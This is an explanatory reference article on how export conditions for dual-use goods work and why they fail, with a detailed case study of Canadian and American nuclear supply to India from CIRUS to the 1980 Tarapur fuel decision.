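# Conditions on dual-use technology exports, and whether they hold under pressure

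## What is an export condition, and how is it supposed to work?

Dual-use technology means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. A fast computer can forecast the weather or help design a warhead, and a reactor that supplies a city with electricity also makes plutonium in its fuel. Governments control this trade mainly by requiring exporters to hold a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the American list of controlled dual-use goods has ten categories, from nuclear equipment to propulsion systems, and officials can also stop exports of unlisted items if the buyer or the purpose worries them.

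A government that receives an export licence application can refuse it, approve it, or approve it with conditions. An export condition is a term that the supplier government attaches to a sale to bind the buyer, the seller or the buyer's government after approval. A conditional approval needs more policing than a refusal, because it depends on how these parties behave once the item is abroad.

Officials often use conditions to approve exports they would otherwise probably refuse. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, covers 21 applications from fiscal years 1991 and 1992 in which a check on the buyer had come back unfavourable. The Commerce Department approved seven of them. A department official told the auditors that in six cases it first added conditions, such as a ban on nuclear use or on passing the item on without US permission.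 The department approved the seventh after the buyer, which had ordered far more switching equipment than it needed, cut its order.

### The main kinds of condition

The simplest condition is an end-use assurance, the recipient's written promise about what it will and will not do with the item. Israel's government, for example, assured the United States that certain American goods sold to Israeli military users would not be used for nuclear purposes. GAO reports that the United States accepted these assurances in place of inspections.

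Other conditions limit who may use the item. The *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, include one that bars nationals of embargoed countries from using the equipment. A quantity cap limits how much the buyer gets. A BIS licence for goods states both a number of units and a dollar value, and the exporter may usually exceed the value by up to 10 percent but may not exceed the number of units.

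Safeguards are accounting and inspection, usually by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Diversion means moving an item, or access to it, to a user or use that the licence does not allow. An inspector might count the spent fuel assemblies in a reactor's storage pond and compare the count with the operator's records. For most other goods, the nearest equivalent is an end-use check, an official visit before or after shipment. An embassy officer might visit a factory to check whether a machine tool is at the location given in the licence.

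Some terms give the supplier some control long after delivery. A consent right lets the supplier approve or refuse later steps, such as passing an item to a third party or reprocessing spent fuel, which means chemically separating out its plutonium. In 1978, Japan needed American consent to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. A right of return lets the supplier demand its goods back if, for example, the buyer sets off a nuclear explosion. A supplier can also license each load of reactor fuel separately. Since a power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, the supplier can then review the buyer's conduct before releasing the next load.

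Finally, a supplier government may ask for money or for investment in its own industry. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 artificial intelligence chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Such a payment does not by itself prevent misuse, and it gives the supplier government a financial interest in the sale.

### The nuclear system

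Before an American company can export a nuclear reactor, its critical parts or its fuel, the United States must have an agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) write in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for Congress, that the United States has concluded more than twenty of these 123 agreements with individual countries. The agreement only sets the framework, and each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licences for reactors and fuel.

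The statute lists nine requirements for the agreement, which include most of the nuclear conditions described above. The partner promises not to use what it receives for explosives or any other military purpose. It must keep the material physically secure. It needs American approval to pass on, enrich or reprocess the material, and to choose where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium. If it detonates a nuclear device or abrogates its safeguards agreement, the United States may require it to return the equipment and material, along with any plutonium it made with them. These terms also apply to plutonium that a supplied reactor produces, even if the fuel came from another country.

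Some safeguards cover only what a given supplier delivered, so a country can run an inspected reactor beside an uninspected one. Others are full-scope, which *United States Nuclear Export Controls* (McManus and Marshall, 1980) defines as IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities within a nation's jurisdiction. After India used foreign technology and material for its 1974 nuclear test, Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978.

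Under the U.S. Code, the partner must guarantee safeguards on supplied items for as long as it controls them, even if the agreement ends. Full-scope safeguards, however, are a condition of "continued United States nuclear supply", so they mainly constrain a country that still wants American fuel or parts.

Because other sellers could undercut these conditions, exporting countries agreed on common terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975, has guidelines that are not legally binding. Under the group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2007), a member should authorise the transfer of listed nuclear items only after the recipient government has given formal assurances. According to the group's overview, if the recipient later passes an item on, the next government is expected to give the same assurances. In 1992 the members adopted full-scope safeguards as a general condition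 of supply to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states, and added separate guidelines for dual-use goods.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its terms for the most sensitive plants in 2011. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) quotes the new terms, which say that suppliers should not authorise transfers of enrichment or reprocessing facilities unless the recipient belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it. The guidelines use "should" throughout, and each government still issues its own licences and interprets the guidelines for itself.

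### The system for other dual-use goods

BIS licenses exports of machine tools, lasers and chips under the Export Administration Regulations, with no 123 agreement required. The duties fall first on a company. The exporter who holds the licence is responsible for complying with its terms, except those directed at another party. This differs greatly from the nuclear system, where one government makes the promise and another can hold it to that promise.

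Since December 2014, every BIS licence has carried a standard sentence limiting the licence to the items, uses and parties in the application. This made many older conditions redundant. If an exporter applies to sell a computer to a civilian hospital, BIS no longer needs to write "no military end use", because the licence doesn't cover military use. BIS adds a special condition when the application is vague or asks for more than the agency will allow. Breaching a condition can lead to administrative or criminal penalties. A licence may also carry a "rider", which contains explanations or reminders but imposes no duty of its own.

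A licence requirement can also depend on the buyer or the use. The BIS Entity List names foreign parties and specifies which exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, an exporter needs a licence to send even an ordinary item to most countries if it knows the item will be used in nuclear explosive work or certain other nuclear activities. Officials reviewing the application consider the assurances offered, whether the buyer has diverted items before, and whether the country has full-scope safeguards.

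European governments make more use of licences that cover many shipments at once. Bauer and Bromley's *The role of industry in dual-use and arms trade control* describes the conditions on these licences, as of 2015, as duties on the exporter, such as keeping records or running an internal compliance programme. In many states nobody systematically reports those records to the government.

Between 1949 and 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist states through a committee called CoCom. A member that wanted an exception for a listed item needed the others' consent, so one government could block another's sale or insist on conditions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, has a wider membership that includes Russia. Its members share a control list and exchange information, but each decides on its own licences, and none can veto another's.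 If one member attaches a strict condition to a sale, a competitor in another member country may offer the same product without it.

### One condition from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an American company wants to sell a high-powered laser to a foreign university that shares its campus with a military research institute. The Defense Department's reviewers will accept the sale if the institute's staff cannot use the laser.

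Bargaining over conditions comes before the licence is issued. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the reviewing agencies have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. If BIS leans towards denial, it tells the company what changes would make it reconsider, and the company has 20 days to respond. BIS can stop the clock while the company negotiates with the foreign parties and gets their agreement, or while BIS asks the university's government for an assurance. The company, which wants the sale, is the go-between throughout. Agencies that disagree can escalate the matter through three committees and finally to the President.

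The wording of the condition determines what counts as a breach. "No military use" would let an officer from the institute run a civilian experiment. "No access for institute staff" would prevent that, but it leaves open whether the university may run an experiment on the institute's behalf and hand over the data. The company must give the university the condition in writing and, if the licence requires it, obtain a written acknowledgement.

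After delivery, an American official may visit the laboratory. The visit is useful only if the official knows what to look for, but GAO found in 1994 that Commerce often left the special conditions out of its requests to embassies. An official who didn't know the conditions would confirm only that the laser was on campus.

Even if the official finds institute staff at the controls, someone with authority must still decide that this is a breach, and the evidence may be less clear than a name in a logbook. In a nuclear case, the President decides whether a country has "materially violated" its agreement, which is a political judgement as well as a factual one.

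BIS may respond to a breach by revising, suspending or revoking the licence without notice, and may order back a shipment that is still on its way. The 2018 export control act set criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties are easier to enforce against an American company than a foreign university. The practical sanction against the university is to withhold spare parts, service and future sales, perhaps by adding it to the Entity List. The equivalent sanction in nuclear trade is to stop exports and demand that the country return what it already has.

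### Five ways to fail

A condition can fail at any of these stages, and one sale may involve more than one kind of failure. The five kinds differ in who acts and in what happens to the condition.

A condition is *waived* when the supplier decides not to apply it. American nuclear law allows this in several places. The President may exempt a new agreement from any of the nine requirements, though Congress must then pass a resolution of approval. He may also let exports continue to a country that has broken the rules if he determines that stopping them would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger US security. Kerr and Nikitin note that this second decision stands unless Congress adopts a resolution against it within 60 days of session. A change in the general rules can also waive conditions. When BIS stops requiring a licence for an item, the conditions on units already licensed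 lapse too, although earlier breaches remain punishable.

A condition is *renegotiated* when supplier and buyer replace it with a different one that is still binding. Japan at first needed American consent for each transfer of spent fuel to Europe. In 1988 the two governments agreed that the United States would give its consent in advance for 30 years. The United States kept its formal right of consent but gave up the chance to review each shipment before approving it. Whether such a change counts as failure depends on whether the new condition still serves the old one's purpose, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about that.

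A buyer or middleman *evades* a condition by secretly getting round it while it remains in force. Methods include false statements of use, front companies, resale through third countries and, for computers, remote logins. Official visits do not always detect evasion. In May 1989 American officials toured Bader General Establishment, an Iraqi plant that had applied for a machine tool, and judged it a reliable recipient. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that the plant had been a primary contributor to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The Commerce Department had returned the application without approving it.

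A condition is *left unchecked* when nobody verifies that it is being met. Between fiscal years 1988 and 1992, the United States obtained 543 government assurances against nuclear use, most of them for computers, but had no systematic effort to verify them. An official of the US arms control agency told GAO that checking might look like a refusal to take a foreign government at its word. Officials knew of no violations, but they were not looking for any, so this is weak evidence that the promises held.

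Last, a condition becomes *irrelevant* when the buyer turns to an alternative supplier, meaning another source, foreign or domestic, that can replace what the first supplier withholds. A utility can buy its next load of fuel from another country, or a data-centre company can switch to a chip made at home, without breaking any promise. The old terms may still bind the old equipment, but the first supplier can no longer threaten to stop deliveries, so it loses much of its ability to enforce those terms.

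## Why would a supplier enforce a condition once the sale is made?

Suppose a supplier has sold a country one reactor and hopes to sell it three more. Inspectors then find that the buyer has moved spent fuel without permission. The supplier can call off the planned sales, which would anger its own exporters and a friendly government and might not bring the fuel back, or it can accept the buyer's explanation and keep pursuing them.

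Suppliers face what political scientists call a commitment problem. A supplier may intend to enforce a condition when it signs the contract, but find after delivery that enforcement would do it more harm than good. The buyer can foresee this, and may readily accept a strict condition because it doubts it would face serious consequences for breaking it.

A supplier has some reason to act, because the breach may threaten its own security and other buyers will notice if it does nothing. Kaplow (2014) found strong support, in data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, for the view that a regime's past record of compliance affects whether states comply later. Those data concern an international regime, but a single seller probably faces something similar. But the supplier loses the cancelled orders at once, while the benefit of a tough reputation comes gradually, over many later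 sales.

### A simple model

The following inequality is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. A recipient keeps its promise when

p × q × V × (1 − s) > G

Here p is the chance that the supplier detects a breach, and q is the chance that it then acts. V is the value of continued supply to the recipient, s is the share of that value an alternative supplier can replace, and G is what the recipient gains from the breach. The left-hand side is the recipient's expected loss from breaking its promise.

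Suppose the supply is worth V = 100 to the recipient. If the supplier detects half of all breaches, acts on 40 percent of those it detects, and has a rival who could replace 70 percent of the supply, the recipient's expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 × 0.3 = 6. The recipient will break its promise for any gain larger than 6. If detection stays the same but the supplier acts on 90 percent of the breaches it detects and the rival can replace only 10 percent of the supply, the expected loss rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 × 0.9 = 40.5. Perfect detection in the original case would have raised it only to 12.

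A high s tends to lower q, because a supplier that cuts off its customer may lose that customer for good if a rival can replace most of the supply. V covers only future deliveries, so it is larger for a reactor that needs regular refuelling than for a machine that runs for ten years without help.

The model leaves out several factors. A government that believes it needs a nuclear weapon to survive may value G above anything a supplier could withhold. A leader who defies a foreign supplier may gain popularity at home through national pride, so a public threat can make a breach more attractive. The supplier might also impose penalties unrelated to the item, such as ending military aid.

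The calculation also omits the chance, r, that a recipient loses its supply even if it keeps its promise. Including it makes the expected loss from a breach (p × q − r) × V × (1 − s). With r at 0.1, the 40.5 above falls to 31.5. A threat works poorly on a government that expects punishment whatever it does. Miller (2019) makes a similar point about sanctions on nuclear programmes, recommending that governments make relief "prompt and meaningful" when a target agrees to a bargain.

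### Allies and adversaries

Cutting off a buyer is a kind of economic sanction, and most of the relevant research is about sanctions in general. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that governments often sanction adversaries but rarely win concessions from them. He adds that they seldom sanction allies, but can win significant concessions when they do.

The explanation depends on whether the two governments expect further disputes. A government that expects many will worry that giving way now will weaken its position next time, so it resists even when that does it considerable harm. An ally has less reason to worry about this and can give more weight to its immediate losses. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) argues that a government that expects few conflicts with the target will threaten sanctions only if they would do little harm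 to itself and a lot to the target.

In the model's terms, q is high for adversaries and low for allies, but adversaries give way less often when threatened with the same level of harm. Drezner supports the argument with statistical tests and case studies, including American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation on the Korean peninsula. However, if governments threaten allies only when carrying out the threat would hurt the ally a lot and themselves little, the success rate against allies comes from unusually favourable cases, and a typical threat against an ally might succeed less often.

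Severe economic damage does not guarantee concessions either. Drezner's *How not to sanction* examines the UN sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars and the sanctions the Trump administration reimposed on Iran from 2018. Both imposed crippling costs but won no observable concessions.

### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

A record of failed sanctions can understate how well the threat of sanctions works. For example, an American threat to withdraw support might deter eight of ten governments that are considering a nuclear weapons programme. The two that go ahead are probably those that want the weapon most or need American support least, and they might continue even after the United States sanctions them. A researcher who studied only the sanctions that were imposed would count two failures and miss the eight governments that the threat deterred.

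Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that a selection effect has hidden most of what sanctions achieved, because the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they cannot. On this account, sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to halt weapons programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting new ones. The same caution applies to export conditions, because the buyers that suppliers have cut off are often those that had already decided they could manage without the supply.

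A profile of the author, Brown University's Nicholas Miller, summarises the evidence. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had already begun. In a roundtable on Miller's later book for ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, Julia MacDonald found the argument about sanctions convincing and well supported. But another explanation is hard to rule out. Many countries that depend on the United States also have its military protection, so they have less need for a bomb.

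Miller dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Such a law partly solves the commitment problem, because if a statute requires a cutoff, the president has to justify continuing supply, and a foreign government has more reason to expect a high q. But the statutes also allow waivers, and a later Congress or president may not share the commitment. The ISSF roundtable also asks whether congressional activism on non-proliferation can survive partisan polarisation, and cites President Trump's reversal of his predecessor's Iran deal.

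### Competition among suppliers

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) puts more weight on the number of sellers. When several countries sell nuclear technology, each fears losing the order to a rival, so buyers can bargain for a better price, better equipment and looser terms of use. Buyers have this leverage even in talks with a single supplier, because both sides know that others would take the order.

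The great powers try to limit this competition by restricting sales and insisting on safeguards. Gheorghe argues that they do this best when one power dominates, and worst when several powers are hostile to each other. The theory broadly fits the record. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

The numbers are small, and trade does not explain every case. The United States and Britain are among the early seven, but Gheorghe does not list either as a country whose programme the nuclear market helped. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) argues instead that a supplier's strategic position, more than its interest in sales, explains whether it provides sensitive nuclear assistance. A supplier that has little to fear from the buyer's bomb may not want to enforce a condition.

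Gheorghe and Miller explain the same decline in new weapons programmes. The stricter market in Gheorghe's account begins in 1975 and the American policy in Miller's begins in 1976, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Their theories differ on what a country that relies on American protection will do if another supplier offers it a reactor with weaker safeguards. Gheorghe's implies that the country will take the offer or use it to extract easier terms from Washington, while Miller's implies that it will turn it down, because accepting would risk military and economic support that no reactor vendor can replace.

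CoCom shows how competition can weaken controls even among allies who can veto one another's sales. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, judge that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it controlled a narrow list of militarily significant goods. A member could ask for an exception if it could show that an item was no longer militarily significant or unlikely to have a military use. During the détente of the 1970s, these exceptions rose to thousands a year. As the United States asked for more, so did the other members. The Nixon administration, for example, let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance.

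Some suppliers broke the rules outright, and each breach gave the next supplier a reason to think its own restraint was pointless. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The Soviet Union used the Toshiba machines to make quieter submarine propellers. French officials later defended their country's sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

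Punishing an ally's companies was difficult. When the United States extended its sanctions to European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

Scholars disagree about how much CoCom achieved. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a critical role in the West's Cold War victory. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls probably mattered, but that the Soviet economy's failure to absorb foreign technology mattered more. They cite a Defense Department estimate that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s.

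Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* reports that repeated statistical tests find either no link or a negative one between cooperation among countries and the success of sanctions. This is surprising if rival suppliers weaken enforcement, because sanctions that many countries impose together should then work better. Governments have most reason to recruit partners when the target is stubborn, which may explain part of the result. A large coalition may also look united when it announces sanctions but break up as its members resume trading.

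### Control of a hub

A supplier is in a stronger position if every alternative also runs through its territory. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many global networks grow unevenly, until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions suited to using that authority, can gather information from the hub's traffic or deny an adversary access. Control of a hub can therefore raise the chance of detecting a violation and reduce the share of supply that the target can replace.

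Farrell and Newman tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. A state that controls the hub of either network can withdraw access at any time. But a buyer can keep running a machine that has already been delivered, even after the supplier has cut off everything else.

Lind and Mastanduno expect even a strong hub to lose its power over time. The target stockpiles, finds substitutes and builds its own industry, while the controlling state is tempted to extend its restrictions until its partners stop cooperating. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that a supplier can impose real costs on an adversary that depends on it alone, but Lind and Mastanduno predict that those costs will shrink. Drezner adds that an adversary may refuse to change its behaviour even while the costs are high. These predictions are compatible if denying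 a technology and winning compliance are separate aims. An export condition depends more on compliance, because the buyer already has the goods.

### Telling civilian from military use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that what governments can verify depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, outsiders need intrusive inspections. But if the technology is widely integrated, inspectors checking one thing may learn secrets about many others, so governments will refuse to let them in.

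Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But the technology is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, which makes inspection tolerable. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal civilian nuclear secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons and drones in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widespread. They expect artificial intelligence to belong there too.

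They examined 24 technologies over 29 periods, and rated 23 of the periods as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. They did the coding themselves and found no contrary case, so an independent check would be useful. They studied agreements to limit weapons and left out components such as microprocessors, although they say that most of the excluded technologies would have counted as widespread, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Their results therefore suggest that conditions on a chip's use would be difficult to verify, but they did not test this.

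A supplier that detects a breach may not act on it. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which examines American decisions about nuclear violations, argues that a state that knows of a violation will sometimes choose not to publicise it. An inspection system can therefore make detection more likely without making the supplier more likely to act on what it finds.

### Disagreement inside the supplier government

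The model treats the supplier as one decision-maker, but several agencies usually share the decision. Trade officials hear from exporters who will lose orders. Defence officials have more reason to fear blame if the item turns up in a weapon. Diplomats may want to relax the condition in exchange for something else. During the Cold War, according to Lind and Mastanduno, State Department officials at times favoured easing technology controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms control. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers sold in ordinary shops.

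Legislators also apply pressure. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks built at a plant with Western equipment, American politicians publicised the connection, and officials became more cautious about approving sales. The pressure continued in later administrations. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno about fighting the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies "every day" to keep the list of controlled technologies small.

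These pressures can make a government strict about new licences but slow to punish a breach. A defence official who objects to a licence application can hold up the sale, because nothing ships until the agencies settle the matter. After delivery, the same official has to persuade colleagues to act, and a trade or foreign ministry that wants to protect the relationship can ask for more evidence while the buyer keeps using the item.

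## Why did withholding reactor fuel fail to move India?

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. The United States kept selling India reactor fuel for several years, then stopped because India would not open all its nuclear plants to inspection. Neither cut-off persuaded India to accept those inspections. By the time the United States stopped, India held more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in spent American fuel, and France was ready to take over as supplier.

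### The CIRUS reactor and the word "peaceful"

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme. Under the terms summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design and manufacture and train the staff, while India would provide the site and the labour. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States agreed to supply the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. Natural uranium needs no enrichment, and the agreement allowed the fuel to come from either Canada or India, so the suppliers had little left to withhold once CIRUS was running.

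They also had few ways to check the promise. IAEA safeguards did not cover CIRUS because they did not exist when Canada supplied the reactor, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out. Canadian inspectors did visit, and in June 1968 they found signs that the operators had irradiated fuel only lightly, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), a news report on declassified American records. Operators who want weapons-grade plutonium take the fuel out early, because the longer uranium stays in a reactor, the more its plutonium fills up with isotopes that make a bomb harder to build. The Canadians thought India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. But the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, judges that the agreement left India wide scope to use the spent fuel for explosives.

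Much of the legal dispute was over the meaning of "peaceful". India had bought the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Engineers at the time proposed using nuclear explosions for large construction projects, and the United States had itself experimented with the idea. The clause did not settle whether digging a harbour with a nuclear charge was a peaceful purpose.

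A State Department (1970) telegram quotes the clause and gives the American view that it was not. American officials argued that nobody could distinguish the technology of a peaceful explosive from that of a weapon, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing the other. McManus and Marshall agree that the two designs are substantially the same. American officials stated this position to India's Atomic Energy Commission in an aide-memoire, a formal diplomatic note, which State Department (1972) papers date to 16 November 1970. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

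The American reading of the 1956 heavy water agreement made technical sense, but Washington presented it 14 years after signing, and India rejected it. India's reading fitted the agreement's loose wording, but would have let India build and test a bomb as long as it called the device something else. Adding a few words to ban nuclear explosives of any kind would have removed the ambiguity.

India tested its device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design. In a telegram sent on the day of the test, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an American diplomat warned that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, the United States had "a problem" with the Indian government. He had also reviewed Indian officials' statements on nuclear policy and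 found "no dissimulation" in them. The officials had talked openly about studying peaceful explosions.

Indian officials were less candid about the materials. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told a Senate hearing six years later that they had lied when they called the device entirely Indian, because the reactor contained American heavy water. The State Department at first supported the Indian claim but later had to retreat from it. The U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) contains his testimony and much of the legal argument about what the United States should do next.

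### How Canada and the United States responded

Before India's nuclear test, Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned the Indians directly not to use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear device. Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment after the test, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the Soviet Union filled the gap. It had tried to discourage the test, but afterwards it put good relations first and did not criticise India.

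Canada also could not take back what India had already learned. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many of the reactors India was running or planning in 2006 used Canadian designs and technology. CIRUS ran until 2010 and, according to Dawn, produced much of the plutonium for India's weapons.

The American response was much milder. Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained at the 1980 hearing that Washington had not even protested against India's use of American heavy water. Officials had delivered the American warning in 1970, while President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger gave the Indian programme low priority. In 1972 Schneider told a Canadian diplomat that punitive measures would depend on whether a test violated existing agreements, and the heavy-water contract left room for dispute about whether it would.

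American diplomats also doubted that pressure would work. In January 1972 the embassy in New Delhi saw nothing outsiders could do to influence India's atomic policy, and two months later the embassy in Ottawa thought pressure would make a test more likely. The United States made no serious threat before the test, so nobody can tell whether they were right. State Department analysts, however, listed the possible loss of foreign assistance among the reasons India might hold back.

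### The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

A month after the test, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that America's own safeguards had been "lousy". The foreign minister asked how they could stop the technology spreading, and what he should say to Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy. Kissinger apparently had no answer. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how he then approached the other sellers.

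American officials had seen the problem before India's test. Exporters that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an informal body, the Zangger Committee, which listed nuclear goods that required IAEA safeguards. The list covered materials and equipment but not technology. France, a major exporter, belonged to neither the treaty nor the committee, so it could take a sale if the others insisted on safeguards.

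Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference. The group's founding members were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. French participation was crucial because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats worried about seeming to join a "cartel" against countries with no nuclear industry. They also opposed full-scope safeguards, which they associated with a treaty France had refused to sign.

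France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which meant it could not adopt full-scope safeguards over French objections. Canada argued for them, but the United States stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating France. The 1975 guidelines required IAEA safeguards on listed exports and "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology, but they still allowed members to sell to a country that kept its other plants closed to inspectors. George Vest, the American official who helped found the group, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing weapons capabilities of its own. The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because its members still disagreed about full-scope safeguards.

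### The fuel promise for Tarapur

The United States had also supplied India with two power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. These burn low-enriched uranium, which India did not produce, so Washington had leverage over Tarapur that it lacked over CIRUS. According to President Carter's April 1978 message to Congress, in the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, the United States had agreed to supply all of the station's fuel, and India had agreed to use only American fuel there. The agreement ran from 1963 to 1993. Tarapur was under IAEA safeguards.

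The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 extended its full-scope condition to this old arrangement after a grace period of about two years. To keep receiving American fuel, India would have to open all its nuclear plants to inspection, including those to which the United States had contributed nothing. If Congress had applied the condition only to new agreements, India could have kept receiving fuel until 1993. The House committee considering the bill named India and South Africa as the countries it would affect most. Joseph Nye, then a State Department official, objected to what he called an "18-month guillotine", which would stop fuel exports if talks had not succeeded by then.

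*Breach of an agreement*, an Indian editorial of the period from the Girilal Jain Archive, makes the case against the Act. It accepts Prime Minister Morarji Desai's statement to parliament that the United States had not formally broken the agreement, but argues that the United States had broken it in essence, since it would now keep its promise only if India met a demand outside the original deal.

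This argument is strong for new fuel. A government cannot normally use its domestic law to excuse breaking an international agreement, and India had given up the right to buy fuel elsewhere in return for the American promise. But Indian officials also held that if deliveries stopped, India would no longer be bound by its side of the agreement and could reprocess the spent fuel as it saw fit.

Americans had two main replies. Rowen argued that India had violated the spirit of its earlier undertakings by using CIRUS for a bomb. He thought the United States owed India, at most, enough fuel to keep the reactors going, with no extra stock. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief written in about 1984, concentrates on the spent fuel. It argues that the United States had the right to prevent India from extracting the plutonium. India also claimed that after 1993 it could use the plutonium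 for anything, including weapons, and the brief treats that claim as a breach already committed.

The Wisconsin Project's case for controlling the fuel already delivered to Tarapur is more persuasive than Rowen's case for withholding new fuel. A dispute over a Canadian reactor did not clearly cancel the American promise to supply Tarapur, so the United States may have been wrong to stop deliveries. Even if it was, India's duties at Tarapur did not obviously lapse when deliveries stopped, and India may still have been bound not to reprocess the fuel it had.

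### The regulator refuses and the president overrides

The first application to come up after the Act was for 7,638 kilograms of fuel. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split 2–2 on it, and Carter authorised the export himself. He argued that refusing would undermine his efforts to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. In March 1979 the commission approved another shipment. John Ahearne, later its chairman, voted in favour because Desai's government had turned away from nuclear explosions. Indira Gandhi returned as prime minister in 1980 and would not rule out further explosions.

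On 16 May 1980 the commission formally voted 4–0 against licensing two further fuel shipments. Its main disagreement with the State Department was about dates. The new condition applied to any application filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier applications if the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. India's two applications met the September cutoff, but by May neither shipment had been made.

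The State Department took "would occur" to mean the shipping date planned at the time of the application. Leonard Bickwit, the commission's general counsel, took it to mean the actual shipping date. He pointed to a pending 1975 application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa. On the State Department's reading, the government could approve that application years later without full-scope safeguards. Bickwit called this reading "not defensible". But two months earlier, in a case about fuel for Spain, another of the commission's legal offices had called the same question "extremely close", though it also thought there was probably a deadline.

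Carter authorised the exports on 19 June 1980. His message, Carter (1980), *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, covered 39,718 kilograms of fuel, as well as spare parts. He adopted the State Department's reading, which let him maintain that he was making no exception to the full-scope condition, although on the commission's reading he was waiving it. He also had private doubts. In May his national security adviser had reported strongly negative reactions to the planned export, in Brzezinski (1980), *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. Carter wrote beside the paragraph, "I'm also concerned about the wisdom of the earlier decision."

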